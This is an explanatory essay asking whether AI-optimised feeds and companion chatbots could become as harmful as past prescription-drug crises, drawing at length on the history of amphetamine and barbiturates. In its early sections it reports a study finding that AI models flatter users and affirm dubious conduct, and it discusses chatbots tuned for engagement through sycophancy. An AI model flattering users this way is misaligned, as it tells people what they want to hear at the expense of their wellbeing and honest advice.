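# Could AI-driven addictive products do as much harm as past drug crises?

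## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Social media feeds, betting apps and chatbots increasingly use artificial intelligence to choose, and now often to make, what each user sees. Their makers measure how people respond and adjust the products to keep people using them. Some writers argue that products adjusted this way could become as addictive as the worst drugs and do as much damage. They point to legal drugs as precedents. Amphetamine, sleeping pills, cigarettes and the opioid painkiller OxyContin each reached millions of people through doctors or shops, and governments took years or decades to get the harm under control.

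Milder versions of this worry are already common in medicine. Researchers now want problematic internet use treated as a global health concern (*Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern*, The Irish Times, 2026). The comparison with drug crises goes further because it is a claim about the scale of the harm.

### The argument and who holds it

No single author defends the whole argument. Assembled from several, it has four premises and a conclusion:

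1. Technology concentrates the things people like, and some of the results are addictive.
2. AI lets firms optimise a product directly for use.
3. Firms profit from use, and most of all from the heaviest users.
4. Customs and laws adapt slowly.
5. So the harm could reach the scale of a drug crisis before society contains it.

The idea of concentration comes from *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, by the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2010). He pointed out that hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack are all more concentrated forms of something less addictive, as heroin is of opium. Graham saw this as ordinary technological progress, which makes things do more of what people want. The same process produces cures for diseases and better solar cells, but it causes trouble when people want something they would rather not want. He found the same pattern in processed food, in online games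 that had replaced checkers and solitaire, and in Facebook, which held people's attention better than television did. Because technology accelerates, he expected addictiveness to increase more in the next 40 years than it had in the previous 40.

Graham is also the main source for the premise about slow adaptation. He wrote that societies do develop "antibodies" to addictive things, and used cigarettes as his example. Smoking spread like an infection through a population with no previous exposure to it, and became so normal that his parents, who did not smoke, kept ashtrays for guests. Decades later it had become a seedy habit that people pursued outside office doors. Legislation contributed much to this change, but he thought it could pass only because customs had already changed. The whole process took about 100 years. This is a single case with no exact start or end date, so it can't establish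 a general rate, but it does show that a very harmful product can stay respectable for a lifetime.

The best source on the profit motive is the historian David Courtwright's *Limbic Capitalism Has Been Driving Addiction for Hundreds of Years*, a chapter from his 2019 book *The Age of Addiction*. "Limbic capitalism" is his name for a business system in which global industries, often with help from governments and criminal organisations, encourage excessive consumption and addiction. Their products deliver quick rewards to the limbic system, the part of the brain that handles pleasure, motivation and long-term memory. In an interview with Damage Magazine, *What is Limbic Capitalism?*, Courtwright said that in nearly every such industry the vast majority of revenue comes from the heaviest 10 to 20 percent of customers. Firms therefore push customers towards heavy use and try to recruit them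 young.

Many businesses that nobody calls addictive also depend heavily on a small share of their customers, so Courtwright's figure is better evidence of an incentive than of addiction. That incentive is real, and it is older than computers. In a Rorotoko piece about his book, Courtwright wrote that digital technology "supercharged" existing limbic capitalism by making tempting products easier to reach, cheaper, more heavily advertised and more anonymous, for people with weaker social ties.

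Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024), two researchers at the MIT Media Lab, extend the argument to generative AI, which can write, talk and draw and which neither Graham's essay nor Courtwright's book covers. In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, they wrote that TikTok and its rivals are still "bottlenecked by human content" because their software can only choose each viewer's videos from those that people have already made. Generative AI can produce new material on the spot and fit it to one person's preferences. Their main concern was the companion chatbot, a conversational AI that people use mostly for friendship, romance or emotional support. It can reflect back whatever the user hopes to find, which researchers call sycophancy, and the user doesn't have to give anything in return.

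Some experimental evidence now supports part of this. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) describes a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI models affirm users more often than people do, even when the users describe dubious conduct. People trusted and preferred the flattering AI, although it left them less inclined to apologise or take responsibility. So a trait that users like can also be bad for them, and a firm that optimises for what users like will tend to strengthen it. However, preferring an AI in an experiment is much weaker than being compelled to use it.

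Mahari and Pataranutaporn also complained that lawmakers showed little interest. In a later podcast, Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, Mahari explained why regulation might be slow. Governments can restrict smoking because smoke hurts bystanders and sick smokers cost the public money, he said, but someone who spends every evening with a chatbot seems to hurt only himself, if anyone, and liberal societies fought hard to keep the state out of people's friendships and love affairs. The courts have nonetheless moved quickly, given that ChatGPT was less than four years old in June 2026. By then, Florida had sued OpenAI, the chatbot firm Character.AI had settled claims against it, and judges had refused chatbots a legal protection that social media companies had long relied on, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Lawsuits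 are an early step, however, and tobacco companies faced them for decades.

These writers are much more cautious about the conclusion than the argument requires. Courtwright wrote that internet addicts "are not overdose candidates" and called heavy use a slow poison that costs people concentration, sleep, work and closeness to others. Mahari said that repeated use is fairly easy to foresee but harm is harder to specify. He suggested three kinds of harm, which were wasted time, a weakened ability to deal with other people, and a loss of dignity. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), a commentary, makes the most direct comparison, rating the business model of AI companies above that of drug cartels, but it also acknowledges that drugs kill many more people every year than chatbots ever will.

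The argument has a gap in its logic as well as in its evidence. Its four premises concern how strongly products hold people, why firms make them that way and how late the response comes, but not how badly addicted users suffer. A product could be very hard to put down yet do its users little harm beyond some lost sleep. The conclusion therefore requires a further premise, that compulsive use of these products does either grave harm to each user or moderate harm to an enormous number of them.

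### Were the easy gains made long ago?

There is a decent reason to doubt the acceleration, though Graham wrote that no one does. Better technology makes it easier to create addictive products, but the task itself keeps getting harder. Chemists turned opium into heroin in the nineteenth century, when that step was easy to take, and anyone who wants to make something more compelling has to improve on heroin. If each further gain takes more effort than the last, new addictions may appear only at a slow, steady rate, or at a declining one, even as tools improve quickly.

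Graham can answer part of this. His essay warns about existing things becoming more addictive as well as about new ones, and he gives himself as an example. He had avoided most addictions, but the internet "became addictive while I was using it". It did so without any single discovery comparable to heroin. Gambling has changed in the same way. Courtwright told Damage Magazine that a visitor to a Las Vegas casino in 1969 pulled the lever of a mechanical machine, whereas a player on a digital machine finishes a hand of video poker in a few seconds. People might well have thought that the easy ways to make gambling more addictive had been found centuries earlier.

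His argument also doesn't need the pace to quicken, as he claimed it would. Suppose that one seriously addictive product arrives every 20 years, and that customs take 100 years to adapt to each. Society would then always be living with about five products it hadn't yet learned to handle. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the number of such products depends on how fast they arrive compared with how fast people adapt, so even a constant rate of arrival can be too fast.

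Graham gave no measure of addictiveness over time, and his list consists of products that succeeded. AI software that tries out variations on millions of users makes each further increase in addictiveness easier to achieve. This weakens the objection, but easier improvement makes little difference if products are already almost as addictive as they can be. Those who predict a "digital heroin", video generated for one viewer, are assuming that products can still become much more addictive.

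### Addiction, dependence, tolerance and withdrawal

Several of these disputes turn on words that everyday speech runs together.

*Addiction* is compulsive use that continues despite serious harm to the user, who struggles to stop. A man with emphysema who still smokes after trying four times to quit is addicted.

*Physical dependence* is a bodily adaptation to a drug that causes withdrawal symptoms when the person stops taking it. It can occur with or without addiction. Many people on antidepressants, for example, may feel ill if they stop abruptly but do not crave the pills.

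*Tolerance* means needing more of something to get the same effect, as when a coffee drinker who used to need one cup to wake up now needs three.

*Withdrawal* is the distress or illness that follows stopping. The same coffee drinker may have a headache on the first morning without coffee. *Food Addiction in the Light of DSM-5* notes that the DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual, includes caffeine withdrawal but not caffeine use disorder. Millions of people can therefore have withdrawal symptoms from a drug without being diagnosed as addicted to it.

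*Drug dependence is not addiction* (Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman, 2021) argues that confusing the two has done real damage. It reports that nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes physically dependent, but only about 8 percent or fewer of patients on long-term opioids for pain become addicted. The reverse happens with cocaine. People who quit do not vomit or sweat as heroin users do, yet they have severe cravings and often return to it. The paper also cites a review of the medical records of 520 American veterans whose doctors had entered a code for opioid use, abuse or dependence. Only 57.7 percent showed clear signs of an opioid use disorder, and nearly a fifth showed no sign of addiction and were simply taking long-term medication for pain.

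A historical count of people "dependent" on a medicine may include both addicts and patients whose bodies had only adapted to a prescription. Digital products contain no drug for the body to adapt to, so the absence of withdrawal symptoms such as sweats and tremors cannot show that nobody is addicted to them.

### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

The DSM-5, which the American Psychiatric Association publishes, avoids the word addiction and speaks of a "substance use disorder". Khan, in *Substance Use Disorders*, sets out its eleven criteria in four groups:

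- Impaired control: taking more of the substance, or for longer, than planned; wanting to stop or cut down; spending a great deal of time on getting it, using it or recovering from it; craving it.
- Social impairment: failing in duties at work, school or home; carrying on despite trouble with other people; giving up important activities.
- Risky use: using the substance where that is physically dangerous, such as at the wheel; carrying on in the knowledge that it is making a medical or psychological problem worse.
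- Pharmacological signs: tolerance; withdrawal.

A person who meets two or more criteria within 12 months has a disorder. Two or three criteria make the disorder mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe. Withdrawal symptoms that follow proper medical use do not count. Otherwise, a patient who took opioids as prescribed could reach the threshold through tolerance and withdrawal alone.

Only two of the eleven criteria concern how the body adapts to a chemical. A drug user can qualify as a severe case without meeting either, and the other nine are easy to apply to a game or an app. Two criteria are enough for a mild disorder, so two people with that diagnosis may not share a single one. A survey that counts everyone who meets at least two criteria will also report many more cases than one that counts only severe disorder. Szalavitz and colleagues equate addiction with the moderate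 and severe grades, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity rather than a drug. The DSM-5 recognises one, gambling disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder* require at least four signs within 12 months, along with significant impairment or distress. Some of the signs closely resemble those of drug addiction, such as needing to bet more money for the same excitement or growing restless and irritable when trying to cut down. In 2013 the association moved the condition from the impulse-control chapter to the addictions chapter because it resembles drug addiction in behaviour and in the brain's reward circuits (Psychiatric News, *Gambling Disorder to Be Included in Addictions Chapter*, 2013).

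The World Health Organization's international classification of diseases, ICD-11, adds gaming disorder. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a pattern in which a person loses control over gaming, puts it before other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates despite bad consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. Only a small proportion of players meet this definition, which sets no number of hours. Firms instead track engagement, meaning measured use of a product (time spent, messages sent, days returned), which can be very high in someone whose job, health and family are fine.

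Recent research has strengthened the case that gaming disorder is the same kind of problem as gambling disorder. Xinhua's *Gaming, binge eating share traits with recognized addictions* (2026) reports on an analysis of almost 250 systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which compared gambling disorder with other conditions on 75 factors, including personality, mental health and brain function. It found gaming disorder 98.9 percent similar to gambling disorder, but this doesn't show how many players have gaming disorder or whether it ruins them as gambling can.

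Neither manual has a diagnosis for addiction to social media or to chatbots. The commentary in Psychiatric Times, though alarmed in tone, called it far too early to add one for chatbots. Whether heavy use should be called addiction at all is still in dispute.

### Four questions for every case

A drug from the 1930s, a slot machine and a chatbot have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable:

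1. How many people used it?
2. What share of them became addicted?
3. What happened to those who did?
4. How long was it from the first warnings to effective control?

The answers to the first three questions can be multiplied. If *N* people use a product, a share *t* of them become addicted, and each addicted person suffers an average harm *h* in a year, the yearly harm from addiction is roughly *N* × *t* × *h*. The answer to the fourth question determines how many years that harm accumulates. For example, a drug with 10 million users, of whom 10 percent become addicted, has a million addicts. An app with a billion users, of whom 1 percent become addicted, has ten million. The yearly harm is equal if an addicted app user suffers a tenth as much as an addicted drug user. These figures are made up, but a billion users is plausible, since Psychiatric Times put the number of chatbot users above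 a billion within three years.

The share in the second question is the transition rate, the proportion of people who try a product and later become addicted to it. Even for notorious drugs it is a minority. In a dialogue Courtwright wrote about the dispute over food addiction, and quoted in part for Rorotoko, one speaker puts the rate at under 20 percent for crack or heroin. The rate for digital products is much harder to find. By Courtwright's account, surveys in the United States and Europe between 2000 and 2009 reported rates of internet addiction from 1.5 to 8.2 percent, at a time when clinicians did not even agree on what to call the condition. Such surveys also measure how many people have a problem at one time, rather than how many of those who ever tried the product developed one.

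The third question is the hardest to answer in numbers, because a death, a bankruptcy and a year of poor sleep have no common unit. A further question has to cover harm to people who never became addicted, because a product can injure them too, and a drug can injure people without addicting anyone.

The delay starts when doctors or researchers first publish a specific warning. It ends when use or harm falls because of something governments, firms or the public did, which may be long after the first law or lawsuit.

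## Amphetamine in the United States, 1929 to 1971

Amphetamine is a synthetic stimulant that keeps people awake, dulls appetite and lifts mood. The Romanian chemist Lazăr Edeleanu first made it in 1887 and saw no use for it. Half a century later American companies were selling it as a medicine, and by 1970 about one American adult in twenty took it on prescription. Most users got it legally and took it for ordinary reasons, such as to relieve tiredness or lose weight, so amphetamine resembles a consumer product more than heroin does.

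### From asthma drug to mood drug

Gordon Alles, a chemist in Los Angeles, wanted an asthma medicine that could compete with ephedrine, the standard treatment. On 3 June 1929 a doctor injected him with 50 milligrams of amphetamine, about five times the dose doctors later recommended. His nose cleared within seven minutes, and his blood pressure rose steeply. After 17 minutes he had palpitations and a "feeling of well being". He thought he was unusually witty at a dinner party that night, and he slept badly. Distillations' *Fast Times* (2012), a history of the drug, draws on his notes from that day. When he gave the drug to an asthma patient, she felt euphoric but kept wheezing.

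Alles patented amphetamine as a medicine in 1932, and the Philadelphia firm Smith, Kline & French (SKF) bought the rights two years later. SKF already sold the Benzedrine inhaler, a decongestant that contained another chemical form of the same drug. SKF could legally sell Alles's version without testing it, but needed the American Medical Association's permission to advertise it in medical journals. The Association's Council on Pharmacy wanted evidence that a drug was safe and effective. As evidence of safety, SKF relied on a University of Pennsylvania study that looked mainly at blood pressure and found no apparent ill effects. No one studied whether patients could become addicted, which neither the law nor the Council required.

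SKF had more trouble finding an illness to treat. Amphetamine kept people with narcolepsy awake and seemed to calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease, but neither group was large enough to be profitable. In clinical studies it did little for severe depression and often made anxiety and schizophrenia worse, but it seemed to help people with mild depression. Early in 1937 SKF wrote to 90,000 doctors, nearly all the association's members, that the main use of its new Benzedrine pills would be "in improving mood". That December the council allowed SKF to advertise the pills for narcolepsy, Parkinson's disease and mild depression.

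The advertisements then described the symptoms of mild depression to doctors, including pessimism, trouble concentrating, feelings of weakness, and worry about bodily complaints that might have no physical cause. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen, whose work is the main modern source on the drug, notes that a third or more of visits to a family doctor fit the last description. Sales rose from $95,000 to $175,000 in 1938, the first full year of advertising, and to $300,000 the year after. According to a review of Rasmussen's book in Distillations, SKF also used ghostwriters, had contracts that let it block unwelcome findings, and made an undisclosed grant to the chair of the association's drug council.

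SKF had the drug before it had a disease to market it for, and it then described the disease broadly enough to suit the drug. Software companies are in a similar position when they offer relief from boredom or loneliness, which almost everyone feels at times. The parallel is only in how the products are sold, though. Some of SKF's customers really were depressed, and some of them probably felt better after taking the drug.

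### Soldiers, dieters and two drugs in one pill

The Second World War introduced the drug to millions of healthy young men. Smithsonian magazine's *A Speedy History of America's Addiction to Amphetamine* describes how Andrew Ivy, a physiologist at Northwestern University, began testing Benzedrine for the government soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor. At first he found it no better at keeping people awake than caffeine or methamphetamine, a close chemical relative, and his results also showed that it was habit-forming. The military placed a large order in 1942 anyway. By 1943 every American bomber carried Benzedrine in its emergency kit, and in 1945 about 15 percent of the fighter pilots who often flew long missions in Europe were using it frequently.

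The pills did little or nothing for mental performance, but the men who took them tended to overrate their own abilities. The military officially issued them to fight tiredness, but Rasmussen told Smithsonian that the military really wanted their effect on mood, because men on amphetamine seemed confident when they might otherwise have shown fear. He estimated that up to 16 million Americans had been exposed to Benzedrine pills by the end of the war. *Beyond America's War on Drugs* (Golub, Bennett and Elliott, 2015) reports that many soldiers became dependent and kept using the drug as civilians, and that dealers at truck stops sold the pills to drivers who needed to stay alert.

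Dieting made women the next large market. SKF hired Ivy after the war to study the drug's toxicity, and he concluded that it was safe for weight loss. By the 1960s thousands of walk-in clinics were handing out "rainbow" diet pills, which combined amphetamine with other drugs and came in many colours. The pharmacies that filled the prescriptions usually paid the doctor a kickback. In 1969 the journalist Susanna McBee went undercover for LIFE magazine and visited several of these doctors. The first examined her for three minutes, and she left with hundreds of pills.

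Many of these mixtures contained barbiturates, the sedatives then common in sleeping pills, which offset the jitters amphetamine caused. The reputable companies sold mixtures too. SKF's Dexamyl combined a form of amphetamine with the barbiturate amobarbital to keep patients alert without making them anxious, according to Australian Pharmacist's *The amphetamine that was once considered harmless*. Doctors prescribed it for depression, fatigue and dieting. Consumers Union, an American consumer organisation, noted in its 1972 report on drugs that double-blind trials had not fully established that such mixtures worked better than either drug alone.

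### How many pills and how many users

*America's first amphetamine epidemic 1929-1971* (Rasmussen, 2008) is the fullest attempt to measure the epidemic. Rasmussen calls it mainly iatrogenic, meaning caused by medical treatment. No agency had tracked it from year to year, so he reconstructed its size from production figures and surveys made at the time.

The New Atlantis' *The Downer About Uppers*, which reports many of his estimates, puts American production at almost three metric tons in 1945 and nearly 80 tons in 1962. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated 1962 output at eight billion pills, which is about 43 for every American, or enough for 11 million people to take two a day all year. The two figures for 1962 agree if each pill contained 10 milligrams.

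The New Atlantis cites Rasmussen as saying that in 1945 there was enough amphetamine to give half a million people two tablets a day, while Distillations cites him as saying there was enough for a million. Since the army's tablets contained 5 milligrams, the gap could come from different assumptions about tablet size.

There are also reasons to think that eight billion is too high. The largest manufacturers refused to release their output figures, which made it easy to inflate the estimates, according to Rufus King, a lawyer and critic of drug policy whose account is in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy. *Drug Abuse Control Amendments of 1965* (1965), a U.S. Senate committee report, cites testimony that the country produced over nine billion barbiturate and amphetamine tablets a year combined. King gives the official barbiturate output for 1960 as equivalent to about six billion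 capsules, which leaves roughly three billion for amphetamine. This estimate is crude, because the years differ and the capsule sizes are assumptions. It suggests that the true number could be less than half the famous one, though three billion would still have been 16 pills for every American.

Estimates of users don't depend on the production figures. For 1970, Rasmussen's come to roughly the following:

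- Nearly 7 million people used amphetamine on prescription.
- About 10 million used it in all, including those who got it illegally.
- About 4 million sometimes used it non-medically, for instance to get high.
- About 2 million abused it.

Fewer people were addicted to amphetamine than abused it. Smithsonian printed a figure of 3.2 million addicted, which can't be right if only 2 million people abused the drug. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, since 320,000 fits the other estimates well and would be about 3 percent of the people who used amphetamine that year.

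These numbers come from surveys of samples, scaled up to the country. *The abuse of psychotropic drugs* describes a survey from the period of 7,500 people in New York State. It found that 10.7 percent of the population regularly used some legal psychotropic drug, meaning at least six times in the previous 30 days. Those drugs included sedatives and tranquillisers as well as stimulants. Surveys like this depend on what people know and will admit. A dieter with pills in five colours may not have known which of them were amphetamine, and interviewers would rarely have found people who were injecting the drug and sleeping rough. The words "abuse" and "addiction" are also less exact here than in a modern diagnosis, because the eleven criteria of the DSM-5 did not yet exist.

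The total of ten million users is therefore the most reliable of these figures, and the number of addicts is the least reliable. Rasmussen's comparison with later years is similarly uncertain. He found that by the 2000s the numbers of non-medical users and of people with dependence or abuse had returned nearly to their peak of around 1969. Because the population had grown by almost half, the share of Americans affected was still lower.

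### The warnings and the controls

Doctors published the first reports of amphetamine dependence in 1937, when almost everyone who would take the drug over the next three decades had yet to try it. SKF sent its letter and won permission to advertise that same year. Early in the year, Time and the New York Times also reported that students were misusing the pills. Volunteers in an experiment at the University of Minnesota had discovered that Benzedrine helped them stay up to study. SKF had considered selling it as a study aid, but moved quickly to quash the bad publicity.

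In 1945, doctors at a military prison reported that a quarter of the inmates were breaking open Benzedrine inhalers and eating the pads inside. Many became psychotic. An early inhaler held 325 milligrams of amphetamine, roughly as much as 30 ordinary pills, and anyone could buy one without a prescription. According to *Abuse, Toxicology and the Resurgence of Propylhexedrine*, abuse of the inhalers and deaths from it led to the development of a substitute in the 1940s. Yet the FDA did not end over-the-counter sales of amphetamine inhalers until 1959.

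Part of the delay came from an idea of addiction based on heroin, which causes physical illness when users stop taking it. Stopping a stimulant causes no comparable illness, so for years many doctors considered amphetamine merely habit-forming, like coffee. That view weakened after 1958, when the British psychiatrist Philip Connell published a study that found high doses could cause paranoia, delusions and hallucinations in people with no previous mental illness. Doctors could no longer assume that the drug had only revealed an existing mental illness. By 1960 there was also evidence that amphetamine was truly addictive.

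Politicians had started to look into the trade by then. A subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee spent months on the subject before producing *Illicit traffic in narcotics, barbiturates and amphetamines in the United States* (1956). In July 1965, Congress passed the *Drug Abuse Control Amendments of 1965*, which set up special controls for stimulants and depressants and required companies to keep stricter records of what they made and sold.

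Accounts differ on how well the 1965 law worked. Distillations calls it virtually unenforceable, because doctors who overprescribed had little to fear from it. Consumers Union reported that it at least partly cut off the cheapest supply, tablets diverted from legal wholesalers at about 75 cents a thousand. Both could be true, since a record-keeping law can stop pills from leaking out of warehouses without stopping doctors from overprescribing them. Consumers Union also found that the shortage made illegal manufacture profitable on a much larger scale. In the San Francisco area, a well-run laboratory could make between 5 and 25 pounds of "speed" a week.

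Stronger controls followed McBee's exposé, the deaths of several young women and a series of congressional hearings. In 1970 Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act, which sorted drugs into schedules by risk and medical value and provided for production quotas. Amphetamine began in Schedule III. In 1971 the government moved it to Schedule II, for drugs with an accepted medical use but a high potential for abuse, and capped how much companies could make.

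The first specific warning therefore came 34 years before effective control. Someone more sympathetic to the regulators could count from 1958, when Connell's study made the danger hard to dispute, and get a delay of 13 years. The earlier date fits the question better, because a handful of case reports was enough to justify a proper study of addiction without waiting 20 years.

### What the quotas did

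Production fell sharply after 1970. The quota for 1990 was 417 kilograms, according to Drug Enforcement Administration testimony published by PBS. *Amphetamines* (2025) gives figures for later years.

| Year | Metric tons | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | almost 3 | Production, estimated |
| 1962 | almost 80 | Production, estimated |
| 1990 | 0.4 | Legal quota |
| 2000 | 9.0 | Legal quota |
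| 2006 | 7.9 | Production |
| 2021 | 25.3 | Legal quota |

The 1990 quota was less than a hundredth of the 1962 estimate. Even if production in 1962 was only 30 tons, as the Senate testimony implies, the fall was still about seventyfold, which is too large for any plausible error in the old figures to explain. The law contributed to the drop, but doctors also had new antidepressants to prescribe, and amphetamine's reputation had worsened.

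Smaller episodes provide better evidence that cutting the legal supply reduces use. *Effects of legal restraint on the use of drugs* (Smart, 1976) reviewed research on drug laws and found the clearest successes with amphetamines. In 1972, for example, amphetamine use surged among heroin addicts in Washington, D.C., when heroin was scarce. Six doctors had written 12,602 amphetamine prescriptions in a few months, even though the drug was by then in Schedule II. Manufacturers cut their shipments to the city, new guidelines told doctors to prescribe the drug only for narcolepsy and for hyperactive children, and a court gave one heavy prescriber a harsh sentence. Within three months, the share of patients testing positive at a treatment centre fell from 36.3 to 17 percent, and the street price of a tablet rose from $3.61 to $8.30.

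The effect of restricting supply is easier to isolate in Britain. In 1968 manufacturers agreed with the government and the medical profession to supply injectable methamphetamine only to hospitals, with no large publicity campaign and no other legal change. About 40 of the 800 drug users whom a researcher was following south of London had been injecting it regularly, but by 1969 only two still were.

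None of the studies Smart reviewed had a proper control group, and he warned that most could not separate the effects of one measure from those of another. His explanation for the pattern is still convincing. Drug companies and doctors are few, known to the authorities and afraid of losing their licences, so they respond to pressure in a way smugglers don't.

Some users switched to other drugs. Fashionable users moved to cocaine. The addiction historian William White writes in Chestnut Health Systems' *"Speed Kills" or Does It* that many of the heavy users known as "speed freaks" moved to heroin or alcohol. The quotas can't have caused all of this switching, because a free clinic in San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district was already treating 60 heroin users a day by the end of 1969. Dieters could switch to related appetite suppressants that the law did not yet cover. The government controlled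 five of these in 1973, and *Evaluating Drug Control Effectiveness* (Gropper, 1975) found that abuse of them then fell.

Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to the millions of ordinary patients after their prescriptions stopped. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, illegal amphetamine was largely a business of motorcycle gangs and small local producers. If most patients had been addicted, an enormous black market should have appeared. The lack of one suggests that most gave up the drug without going to great lengths to replace it, which fits with only a few percent having been addicted.

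The low supply lasted about 20 years. After the FDA approved Adderall, an amphetamine medicine, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1996, regulators repeatedly raised the quotas. Illegal methamphetamine spread across the country in the same decade. The medicine's return shows that a quota limits supply only as tightly as regulators set it each year. It doesn't prove that the controls failed, because many people with ADHD benefit from the medicine.

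### A crisis with few recorded deaths

Amphetamine seems to have killed few of the many people who took it. Between 1979 and 1991, coroners recorded fewer than 100 deaths a year involving psychostimulants, the category that includes amphetamine and methamphetamine. In 2022 there were about 35,000, mostly from methamphetamine, which is especially deadly when people mix it with the opioid fentanyl.

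The figures from the 1980s come from after the controls, so they provide little direct evidence about the peak. There seems to be no good national count for the 1960s, when coroners may also have attributed some amphetamine deaths to heart failure or accidents. Even if the toll in 1969 was ten times the annual toll in the 1980s, it would have been under 1,000 deaths among ten million users, or fewer than one in 10,000. White notes that most speed freaks did not die of amphetamine, despite the slogan of the time, "Speed kills."

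Most of the damage was to users' minds and daily lives. Heavy users took the drug repeatedly for days until they ran out or collapsed, and over time many became paranoid, confused or violent. No one knows how many developed psychosis. The danger was greatest at high doses, so it was probably concentrated among the 2 million abusers rather than the 7 million patients, although a patient could become an abuser. Consumers Union described people who had kept to the same dose for years and others whose doses had risen fast.

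The harm to patients is harder to see. White observes that a large population of prescription users went unnoticed while the public worried about speed freaks. A woman who took Dexamyl every morning for ten years might have been well treated, or she might have been sleepless, irritable and unable to face a day without it. Her doctor's records would probably look the same in either case. I.M. Matters' *Study details high prevalence of prescription stimulant use, misuse* (2025) describes a survey of American adults taking prescription stimulants. A quarter reported misuse, and 9 percent met the criteria for a use disorder. Those criteria include mild cases, and today's patients take different products for different conditions, so the percentages can't be applied to 1970. They do suggest that misuse is considerably more common than addiction, even when doctors know the risks.

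The Senate committee thought the human toll of drug abuse could not be measured. It listed crime, juvenile delinquency and road accidents among the effects of amphetamines and barbiturates. If so, the drugs also hurt people who never took them. It is unclear how much of this harm was due to amphetamine. A tired truck driver on amphetamine might crash because of the drug, or because he had been awake for 30 hours and would have been more dangerous without it.

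Amphetamine is therefore a better precedent for addictive software that a large share of the population uses, and that seriously harms a minority but causes few deaths, than for software that kills on the scale of today's overdose crisis.

### What carries over to software

Amphetamine's real benefits made it harder to control. It helped people with narcolepsy stay awake, and in the 1930s the psychiatrist Charles Bradley found that it calmed many children with behavioural problems, an early step towards today's treatment of ADHD. A total ban would have hurt these patients, and companies could point to them while selling the drug to a far larger group who needed it less. Chatbots and social media also help some users a great deal. Because a product can be both useful and addictive, evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

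Users were also respectable. They included pilots, students, housewives and President Kennedy, who received regular injections from a fashionable doctor. Into the 1950s, people regarded misuse as slightly naughty. Millions of people had used the drug for years, but opinion turned only when people began to associate it with homeless young people in Haight-Ashbury. Compulsive phone use could escape notice in the same way, since most heavy users have jobs and families.

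The wartime Benzedrine pills made men feel more capable than they were. Users would have rated the drug highly, but their opinion was a poor guide to its effects. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the people who preferred flattering AI were poor judges of its effects in much the same way.

The rainbow clinics also sold the appearance of personal attention. One brochure advised doctors to stock every medicine in more than one colour and never to prescribe the same combination twice, so that each patient would think the pills had been chosen for her. A recommendation system does tailor what it offers to each person, and it can keep adjusting as that person responds, which the clinics could not do with pills.

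No one measured addiction to amphetamine before it went on sale, and the same is generally true of software. Drug regulators now assess abuse potential, which is how likely people are to misuse a drug for its mental effects. In 1937 the main clue to amphetamine's abuse potential was already in the advertising, which promoted the pills for their "striking effect upon mood". A short trial would have confirmed that effect but might have missed addiction, which can take months to develop. A company that tests a new feature for two weeks has the same problem, because an increase in use looks equally good whether people are enjoying themselves or losing control.

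The remedy for amphetamine would be harder to apply to AI products. Amphetamine came from a limited number of factories and passed through licensed doctors and pharmacists, and the government could cap it by the kilogram. Software companies are also few and easy to find, which by Smart's reasoning should make them responsive to pressure. But an app has no physical quantity to cap, and another copy costs almost nothing to make. A regulator would have to limit particular features or the hours people spend, and would first have to decide which of those does the harm.

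## Sleeping pills, tranquillisers and thalidomide in the 1960s

Amphetamine killed few of the people who took it, but the sedatives that doctors prescribed in the same years, sometimes in the same pill, were more dangerous. Barbiturates, then the standard sleeping pills, were addictive and easy to overdose on. The tranquillisers Librium and Valium replaced them and were far less poisonous, but many patients had trouble stopping. Thalidomide, also a sedative, didn't cause addiction, but it injured thousands of unborn children, and the scandal changed American drug law.

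### Barbiturates

Barbiturates slow the central nervous system, so a small dose calms people and a larger one puts them to sleep. Doctors had prescribed them since 1903. In a review published by the United Nations, Fort (1964) calculated that American manufacturers made enough in 1960 for about 33 capsules per person. The recommended uses for one slow-release brand included anxiety, allergies, motion sickness and the menopause.

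Bayh (1972), in *Barbiturate Abuse in the United States*, told the Senate that nearly half a century passed before researchers conclusively showed that barbiturates were addictive. Some doctors had described withdrawal earlier, but others ignored their reports or took them as evidence of only a psychological habit. Experiments at a research centre in Lexington, Kentucky, settled the question in the early 1950s.

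The severity of withdrawal depended heavily on the dose. H. Frank Fraser, who chaired a national committee on drug dependence, told Bayh's subcommittee about 18 patients who took two to four times the usual sleeping dose every day. When they stopped, one had minor symptoms and none had a seizure. Of 18 patients on higher doses, 14 had convulsions and 12 became delirious. Patients who kept to a normal dose might therefore stop without obvious trouble, which may be why some doctors said they had prescribed barbiturates to thousands of people and never seen a case of addiction.

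Barbiturates could also kill people who weren't addicted. About ten times the dose that brought on sleep might be fatal, and drinking alcohol made an overdose more likely. Addiction narrowed the margin, because users needed larger and larger doses to feel the effects while the lethal dose rose much less. The usual estimate at the time was that barbiturates killed about 3,000 Americans a year through suicide and accident. Even a generous guess puts amphetamine deaths at under 1,000 a year at the drug's peak.

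Nobody knew how many people were addicted. Bayh cited a national commission's range of 500,000 to a million, but one doctor in Fort's review estimated only 50,000 "true addicts". Wording may explain part of the gap, since one of Bayh's witnesses treated "physical dependence" as a newer name for addiction.

Most long-term abusers were between 30 and 50 and had started on a prescription for anxiety, stress or depression. One 44-year-old woman, a junior executive, began taking the barbiturate Seconal when her husband's illness disturbed her sleep. Four years later she was taking 20 pills a day and could no longer concentrate enough to work. She got them by taking prescriptions to different pharmacies, and her doctor did not know until the pharmacists began to call him. Because she had never bought a drug illegally, she had little patience with people who did.

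### Cheap sedatives in Australia

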